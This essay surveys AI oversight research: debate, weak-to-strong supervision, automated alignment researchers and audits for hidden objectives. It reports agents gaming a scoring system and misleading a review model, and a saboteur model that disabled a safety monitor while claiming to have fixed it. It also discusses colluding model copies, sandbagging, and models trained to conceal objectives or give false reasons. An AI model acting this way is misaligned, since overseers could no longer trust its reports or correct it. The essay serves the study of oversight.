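If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts all its answers is also right 75% of the time, without providing any oversight. To do better, the judge has to catch errors without rejecting too many right answers. If the judge catches 40% of the wrong answers, the score rises by 10 points, but rejecting about 13% of the right answers cancels the gain. If the model is right 95% of the time, catching 40% of its errors adds only 2 points, and rejecting about 2% of the right answers cancels that. As models improve, sceptical judges have to be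 more and more accurate just to avoid lowering the score.

In the second study, people who checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This happened whether they had only the internet or also followed GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. The result is disappointing because most people would recommend independent research to a doubtful overseer.

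Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, but on factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to be right. Some of the success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This stops helping once the model knows everything the people know.

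### Hearing one side from a very good advocate

A judge with only one adviser has to resist that adviser's persuasion without help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI models have become. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI models moved it.

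| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies themselves, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and stood to win up to £1,000. Many returned for another eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still fell 4.1 points short of the AI. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised their donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

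The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

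After talking to the AI, typically for 14 minutes, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it, which is one of the more worrying figures for an overseer. These were opinions about policy, so we can't say that these people ended up wrong, and most of the effect faded within five to ten months. But an overseer who approves a system after one persuasive conversation may not get to reconsider once the effect fades.

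Hackenburg and colleagues did not test what happens when a second AI answers the first. Debate should help, because an opponent can point out false claims that the audience misses. Keeping the word limits also seems wise, because they remove the advantage of saying more, which is how Kenton's critic won until the researchers stopped it. However, a subtle fault can take more than 150 words to explain.

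### Whether the systems will check each other

Optimists think that developers can get AI systems to check one another by rewarding each for exposing the others' mistakes. The scoring in debate makes this plausible, because every point the solver gains is taken from the critic, and vice versa, so neither can raise its own score by helping the other. This is still true over many rounds, because any help that raises one debater's total score lowers the other's by the same amount.

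But this reasoning applies only to systems that care solely about the score. Suppose a critic notices a hidden fault in a program and would earn one point for reporting it. If the critic wants the fault to stay there more than it wants the point, it will keep quiet. Debate works best between opponents of equal strength, and the easiest way to get them is to use two copies of one model, as Kenton, Elasky and Carro all did. But two copies of one Schemer would presumably want the same things, and so would keep quiet about the same faults. Copies may also miss the same fault because they learned from the same data, and a judge can't tell this from deliberate silence.

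Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that a sufficiently capable system might hack the debate so that both sides win every time. The other debater could win by exposing the attempt, but the researchers were uneasy about depending on that. They also rejected rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent but false story.

Training should discourage silence, since a critic that stays quiet keeps losing points. Kenton and colleagues again ran the closest test. They told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong answers and attack right ones, in effect ordering the two to cooperate against the judge. At first the solver obeyed, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). As training went on, it ignored the order and solved the problems, and its best accuracy was about the same as without the order.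 The critic continued to invent errors and mislead the judge.

This is good news, but training can probably remove an instruction more easily than a goal that a model has learned and conceals. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Training can also reward only what a model sometimes does, so if neither copy ever reports a certain kind of fault, the developer has no report to reward. A Schemer could also report every fault during training and stop afterwards.

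Developers could test the critic by planting faults in the work it reviews and checking whether it reports them. If it misses many, it is not good enough or not trying. If it reports them all, it may still be able to tell real faults from planted ones and leave out the real ones. A critic from another developer, trained on different data, is less likely to share the first system's goals or blind spots. But it would also have to be better than the judge at spotting errors in that system's work, and the strongest available critic may well be a copy of the system itself.

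Some researchers want the advisers to cooperate openly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their differences step by step and present the judge with what they agreed on. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. Weak judges apparently find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between opposing arguments. But the advisers no longer gain anything by exposing each other, which leaves the weakest judges with the least protection if both advisers want to mislead them.

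## Small models that supervise larger ones

Unlike Cotra's child, developers shape the candidate they will rely on. They may not need to be good judges of finished models if the model learns what they meant without copying their mistakes. This is probably the best objection to the hiring analogy, and researchers have tested part of it by putting small AI models in the child's role and having them supervise larger ones.

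### Trained, not hired

In the essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can read and change every weight in a model, put it through the same situation as often as they like, and choose what it learns from, none of which anyone can do with a job applicant. They also think that training tends to disrupt secret plans, because the parts of the network that hold such a plan could instead be used to raise the training score.

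Pessimists often reply with the example of evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and ended up with people who use contraception. Pope answers in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for wanting it. AI models, however, are exposed to human values directly in training, so developers have something to reinforce.

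That is a real difference, but a model can understand a value without holding it, and a Schemer needs to understand its trainers' values too. Training also rewards only what the overseer can score. Suppose raters judge 95% of answers correctly and get the other 5% wrong. A model that knows every answer and always tells the truth scores 95%, while one that gives the answers it predicts the raters will consider correct scores 100%. Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* calls the second strategy playing the training game. It argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do this is claiming to know a specific way gradient descent consistently misses the best score, and that researchers should first show they can predict such failures correctly many times.

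*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* argues that almost all of Pope and Belrose's essay would have to be discarded if developers train future AI differently. It also argues that competition between developers could end in disaster even if control has an easy technical solution.

Still, training doesn't reach the best possible score, at least because it stops after a limited number of examples. Telling the truth may be easier to learn than a long list of the raters' mistakes, so a model might learn it first, even though it would lose a few points where the raters are wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

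### A weak teacher for GPT-4

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small model. They were a team at OpenAI, and their experiment went like this:

1. Train a small model on the right answers to a task. This is the supervisor, and it still makes many mistakes.
2. Have the supervisor answer fresh questions, and train a much larger model, the student, on those answers.
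3. Train another copy of the larger model on the right answers, to see what it can do at its best.
4. Test all three on new questions.

A student that simply copies its supervisor will do no better than the supervisor. To measure how much better it does, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (full ability − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on the correct answers 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. The student has closed three-quarters of the gap between the supervisor's score and its own full ability, even though the supervisor got 40% of the questions wrong. The PGR doesn't measure the size of that gap. It would also be 0.75 if the supervisor scored 60%, the student 61.5%, and the copy 62%.

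The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. (The "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model of this family and not GPT-2 itself.) These were the results, which are now nearly three years old:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-choice language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
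| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Practice on the replies beforehand, without the preferences |

OpenAI's announcement of these results, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), said that a GPT-2-level model could draw out most of GPT-4's capabilities. That is a fair description of only the best language result. The students recovered least on the third task, training a reward model for RLHF, which is the closest of the three to overseeing a real model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models.

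The large gain on language questions came from adding a term to the student's score that rewards confidence in its own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees. Without that term, the student loses points whenever it departs from the supervisor's answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 60% chance, the student firmly favours "no", and the two are weighted equally. The student's target for "yes" is then the average of 60% and 0%, or 30%, so training pushes it towards "no". With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the added term raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse for smaller students.

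The method helps if the student's own opinion is better than the teacher's. It would strengthen a confident mistake just as readily.

The chess result gives some support to overseeing in stages. Teaching the largest model through two models of intermediate size worked better than teaching it directly. But the same method helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

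When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student often improved at first and then got worse because it was learning the supervisor's errors. This happened before it had gone through its examples once. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the percentage recovered, but the researchers could find that moment only by looking at the right answers.

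### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose the teacher labels film reviews as good or bad and gets 70% of them right, with random errors. The student can already tell from its earlier training that 11 of these reviews make the same complaint, so it gives all 11 the label the teacher chose most often for them. That label will be right 92% of the time. The teacher's labels taught the student nothing new about films and only showed it which of the things it had already learned about reviews mattered here.

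If the teacher instead misreads irony and labels nearly every sarcastic review as good, most of its labels on sarcastic reviews will be wrong, and a student that recognises sarcasm can learn the mistake perfectly. In early experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues found signs that the harder a teacher's errors were to imitate, the better the student did by default. This is a bad sign for human oversight, since people's mistakes tend to be consistent and therefore easy to imitate, as with the raters who preferred answers that agreed with them.

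Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, in simple two-layer networks, a strong student can learn efficiently from a weak teacher. The student begins with a rough idea of where the answer lies, as a set of *s* directions among a much larger number. The number of examples it needs grows roughly as *s*^1.5, regardless of the size of the whole problem. The weak teacher needs far more examples to learn the same task. But the proof assumes that earlier training has already given the student that rough idea, and it guarantees accuracy only up to a limit that depends partly on the teacher's error.

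A real teacher's errors are seldom random. It makes the same mistake each time it is given the same review, so a student with enough examples can work out the pattern. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the teacher and student are equally capable and both use a simple form of regression. The student still outperforms the teacher, but only if the number of examples falls within a certain range. With too few examples, it learns too little. With as many examples as it has adjustable parameters, the only rule that fits them all is the teacher's, including its errors. Between these two points, the student learns the simplest rule that fits its examples, which can leave out more of the teacher's noise than of its knowledge.

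The range depends on how noisy the teacher is and how the problem is built, and in some cases it splits in two. If the student is larger than the teacher, whichever is scarcer, its examples or its size, does the filtering, and more of the other does no harm. These results are for linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which also found that too many examples from a teacher eventually eliminate the student's advantage. Other explanations from 2025 give the student a different advantage, such as stopping its training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors.

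It would be convenient if the overseer could tell from the student's disagreements whether it had improved. Suppose the right score for some answer is 10 and the teacher gives it 6, so the teacher's squared error is 16. A student that gives it 8 disagrees with the teacher by 2 points, and its squared error is 4. A student that gives it 4 disagrees by 2 points as well, and its squared error is 36. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, prove that things can get no worse than this:

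student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √disagreement)²

Here the errors and the disagreement are averages of squares, and the example gives (4 + 2)² = 36. The overseer can measure how much the student disagrees with the teacher. But she can't tell whether the student moved towards the truth or away from it unless she has the right answers, or a good reason to think that the student is more accurate than the teacher.

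### Confident where the teacher is unsure

A teacher is least able to correct the mistakes its student makes confidently on questions where the teacher is undecided. Osooli and colleagues measured how common these mistakes are. For each pair of replies, they calculated how strongly each model favoured the one that people preferred, from 0 to 100%. They counted the cases where the student was below 25%, and so confidently wrong, while the teacher was between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", but the name is misleading because the measure doesn't show that the student meant to deceive anybody.

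They trained teachers and students either on example replies or by reinforcement learning, and used two collections of human preferences about harmless behaviour. The last two columns show the share of the student's errors that were of this kind.

| Teacher trained by | Student trained by | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Examples | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Examples | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
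| Reinforcement learning | Examples | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same teacher and data, a student trained by reinforcement learning always had a larger share of these errors than one trained on examples. But the worst teacher for a student trained by reinforcement learning differed in each collection, so the problem also depends on where the teacher is unsure. The share tended to be higher when the student's confidence varied more from one answer to the next, so this variation might serve as a warning sign. However, eight combinations, all with Llama models, are too few to rely on, and Osooli and colleagues did not test whether acting on the warning would help.

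A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss all this, because two student models can make the same number of mistakes even if one makes most of its mistakes where nobody can notice them.

### Nine agents in search of a better method

By 2026 AI models could do research on the problem themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working independently, then took five more days and reached 0.97. Together they used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

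The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. The study used small models. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion weights and the student was one with 4 billion, according to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Each agent got a vague starting direction, then came up with its own ideas, ran experiments and posted its findings to a forum that all nine could read. When the researchers left out the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did less well, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

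Several of their methods use the student's predictions to decide which of the teacher's labels to rely on. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and combines that estimate with the student's prediction using Bayes' rule. Say the teacher picks reply A and is right 60% of the time on such questions, while the untrained student gives A a 20% chance. The odds on A are then (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.375, or a chance of about 27%, so the student trains mostly towards B. A simpler method, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the teacher's most confident labels and then on the rest.

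The contest with the two people was not an equal one. They were tuning known methods, and the agents could invent new ones, with far more hours to do it in. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they used this in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- Some tried many random starting points, kept whichever scored best, and built the next model on it.
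- Some worked out the hidden answers to individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up.
- On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither teacher nor student.

Anthropic says it detected these entries and disqualified them. The researchers patched some of the loopholes, and the agents found others. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. I think this part of the study is better evidence about oversight than the headline figure, because here people really were supervising agents that worked faster than they could follow, and they had a precise score and the right answers to help them.

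Unlimited scoring also let the agents practise on the test, in effect, so 0.97 is probably too high. The results on other tasks are a fairer guide. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, and the programming score was still twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second method that Anthropic tried on these tasks scored 0.75 on maths and made the student worse at programming.

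Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it had built for customers, using its normal training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". Anthropic's summary says the method tested was the agents' most effective one, but the technical account says it was the Bayes' rule method, which had scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, nobody has reported a test of the best method on a production model. The method that failed relied on clear judgments of the replies from the untrained model, but its judgments on Anthropic's own data were too weak to correct many labels.

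### From one score to ten kinds of misbehaviour

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a broader job. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Each team worked on one fault for up to two days. A method had to improve the model's results on every one of several tests, or it scored zero. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions did not count.

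The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved scores on another test that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven faults the researchers tackled. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

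This time the researchers had a second model check every proposal before it ran and another model look for cheating afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The numbers are low, but they include only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to hide.

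In most of this work, a very capable model trained much weaker ones, the reverse of the problem people will face. In one early trial, however, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

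That is a good result for so few examples. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, and the unfinished version had already had some training in good behaviour. The safety score also came from a behavioural test, in which another AI model tried to provoke the ten faults in conversation.

### A student with reasons of its own

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their experiment may be too easy. First, their students had been trained on a lot of human writing but very little writing by small AI models, so they had no special skill at predicting a small model's mistakes. The larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than the smaller ones did. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so the easiest thing for it to learn may be to say what the human would say. Second, people can already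 do the tasks, and the students had probably seen similar questions and answers during their earlier training. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out.

They suggested checking the first worry by having third-graders, who are about eight years old, supervise the strongest models. This would be Cotra's story with a real child, except that the child would help train a model instead of hiring an adult.

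Neither worry is about motives. As far as anyone knows, the students in these experiments had no reason to hold back, and the researchers only had to draw out what they knew. A Schemer's reasons to comply are temporary, but if it answered every test question as well as it could, its PGR would be 1, the same as a Saint's.

The larger model could also hold back without getting a low PGR, which compares the student with the same model trained on the right answers. In the earlier example, suppose the model could get 90% right but never shows more than 80%, even after that training. Its PGR should be (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, but the researchers would still calculate 0.75. Training on the right answers ought to make this difficult, since it penalizes every deliberate mistake. On work that people can't mark, there are no right answers to train on, so nobody could calculate a PGR.

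## Auditors who search a model for a hidden objective

The child in Cotra's story can only watch and question the candidates, but an AI developer can also search a model's training text and record the activity inside its network as it runs. This is the nearest thing anyone has to the mind-reading that Cold Takes imagined for the child. If a model has a goal it doesn't disclose, the training text or the recorded activity might reveal it even when the model's behaviour doesn't.

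Researchers test how well this works with auditing games. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and others try to discover what it is.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these games, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave their model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal it. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

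More data from people is hard to get, because there are few expert auditors and nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools to study what happens inside the network. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

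If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the answer, at least one would find it 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which of the ten was right.

Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. An auditor without the tool could also have found this by talking to the model, but would have had to think of asking about water. The success rates may be too high because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents.

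### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a model's activity is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because the network represents most concepts as patterns across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the list *h* as a sum:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

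Each *d* is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each *a* is that feature's current strength. There may be tens of thousands of features. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing *h* accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any moment.

To learn what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts in which it is strongest, or have another AI model describe them. If a feature is strongest in passages about bottled water, they label it "bottled water". The label is a guess, and it can be wrong or too broad to be useful.

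An auditor may still face hundreds of active features. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ranked them by average strength multiplied by the logarithm of 1/*f*, where *f* is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature with a strength of 5 that is active half the time scores about 3.5, while one with a strength of 2 that is active once in 10,000 words scores about 18, so it ranks higher.

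### Small auditors and simple secrets

Cywiński and colleagues also tested a capability gap directly by always using an auditor smaller than the model it audited. They trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a word that the model hinted at but never said, a coded instruction that it followed but would not reveal, and the user's gender. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for.

The best methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor wrote the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the auditor had the model write the user's next message, because the model had mostly been trained to keep the secret in its own messages. When the auditor asked directly, these methods revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

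Sparse autoencoders and similar tools also helped with those two secrets, but less. None of the methods did well with the secret word, partly because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the answer, just as a person can say "no comment" without recalling the details. An auditor who reads the model's activity during the refusal may find no sign of the answer.

### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

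Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, some quietly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some wrote programs that worked only on the test cases and presented them as complete solutions. Further training taught the models not to admit these behaviours.

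The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
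| Chat, and a helper that wrote many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that altered the target's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only what the model writes. The last tool was worse than no tool, because the altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the agent wasted time on these admissions.

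Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The models had learned it either from documents describing it or from sample conversations showing it. All had learned secrecy from good examples, and some had also been penalised in training for confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group (documents and no penalty) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and a penalty). On the easiest group, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models penalised for confessing, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

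Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI laws, and found the bias in 8 runs. With a helper that wrote openings for the model's replies, it found the bias in 15.

In another case, the features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, because the model cheated on its tests, but the agents missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A better auditor might have understood the clue, so some of these failures reflect Haiku's limits more than the tools' limits. Sheshadri and colleagues also think further work on the tools would probably improve the results.

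### False alarms

All 56 models had something to find, and a run could count as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses were wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the agent would report finding something in a model where there was nothing to find. To measure that, auditors need to include some models of that kind.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three versions of Claude trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two models that were not. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the results, and he identified all five models correctly. Random guessing would do that one time in 32.

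The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear examples of sabotage, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts, partly because even the innocent models behaved rather erratically. The researcher found the examples by reading the conversations with the highest scores for bad behaviour. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

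This is encouraging, but the saboteur models were not trained to hide what they did or to behave better when they noticed an audit. Treutlein and colleagues state that they tested only overt sabotage.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably detect models that deliberately underperformed. In the first phase they classified one of five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming on purpose. In the second they classified two of the five correctly.

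False alarms matter more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and that an audit flags 75% of the models that have one and 10% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 7% of the flagged models would have a hidden objective. Passing the audit would lower the chance that a model has one from 1% to about 0.3%. The audit would catch fewer than 75% if some of the models were Schemers that could deceive auditors.

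### When the model gives false reasons

An auditor can often ask a model why it did something. If the model answers truthfully, a tool that reads its internals may seem to work well while adding nothing to that answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Pando* to separate what such tools contribute from what the model's own explanations reveal.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, each by its own secret rule. Each case included ten facts, and each rule used one to four of them. In one scenario, a model deciding whether to break a safety policy might base its decision on whether anyone is logging its actions, but claim to base it on whether the user has authorisation. Some models had learned to explain their true rule, some had no training in explaining themselves, and some had learned to give a false rule that used entirely different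 facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, measured in nats, that the tool adds about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has. If a truthful explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve on that explanation. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats.

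When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These tools calculate how much a slight change in each fact would change the model's leaning towards "yes". The method is closely related to the gradient used in training, but it varies the input and keeps the weights fixed. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. They mostly showed which facts the model was processing, and a model represents those facts whether or not they affect its decision.

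The gain is small when a model lies about its reasons, which is when auditors most need help. The rules were also much simpler than a real objective would be. However, the models were very small, with two billion weights each, and the auditors had only ten examples to learn from.

### Words that a model is ready to say

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for what a model could say about its current activity, whether or not it ever does. Gurnee and colleagues describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens reads to the small part of our own brain activity that we can describe and control.

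It works like this:

1. Take the activity at some layer of the network and change it slightly.
2. Calculate how that changes the final layer, both for the current word and for every later one.
3. Average this effect over a thousand varied texts, which gives one large table of numbers, *J*, for each layer.
4. To read a new piece of activity *h*, multiply it by *J*, then convert the result into words in the way the model normally does at its final layer.

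The result is a ranked list of words that this activity tends, on average, to make the model say. Averaging separates the model's general readiness to mention something from its use of that thing in one text.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply". It wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Words such as "fake" sometimes appeared during safety tests, which is relevant to the problem of models recognising that they are being tested.

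The model seems to use these words in its reasoning. When the researchers suppressed this kind of activity, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is encouraging for auditors because a complicated secret plan would probably need the same activity.

But a goal might also work more like a habit. The lens can't read most of a model's processing, and a model that automatically favours one company in its recommendations might never represent the words "favour this company". Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. Its basic version reads only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

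A list of words is also ambiguous. "Trick" could mean that the model plans to trick the user, suspects the user of tricking it, or is reading about a card trick. The auditor still has to work out which, usually by testing the model's behaviour.

If developers train a model until words like "secretly" disappear from the lens, they could remove the words without removing the intention. It seems safer to use the lens only for checking.

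### Goals that nobody planted

Most of these auditors knew that the model had a hidden objective, so they could keep searching until they found it. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is one, and has to decide when to stop searching if nothing has been found.

Planting an objective can also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the brief extra training used to plant a behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of the model. Cywiński and colleagues saw this in an early version of their study, where tools for reading internals worked unrealistically well on the secret word. The models had trained on little except material related to their secrets, and mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat removed the effect. Searching training data is also more likely to reveal an objective if somebody planted it by writing documents about it. A goal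 that developed gradually from thousands of rewards might have no document that describes it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. With the values in the example, the code gives numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts Gemma misstated the range, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names were causing the mistake.

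The researchers then gave other AI models a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some of these models could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but here none improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

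Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted secret often shows up as something out of place, such as the idea of gold in a conversation that never mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the auditor needs to know how it leads to the behaviour. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one of the tools stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes making such tools clearly useful to auditing agents as an open problem.

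These were mostly small mistakes and odd habits, not objectives, and the predictors could read the model's activity but not alter it. The tools might do better at finding a persistent goal, or when used by an auditor who can experiment.

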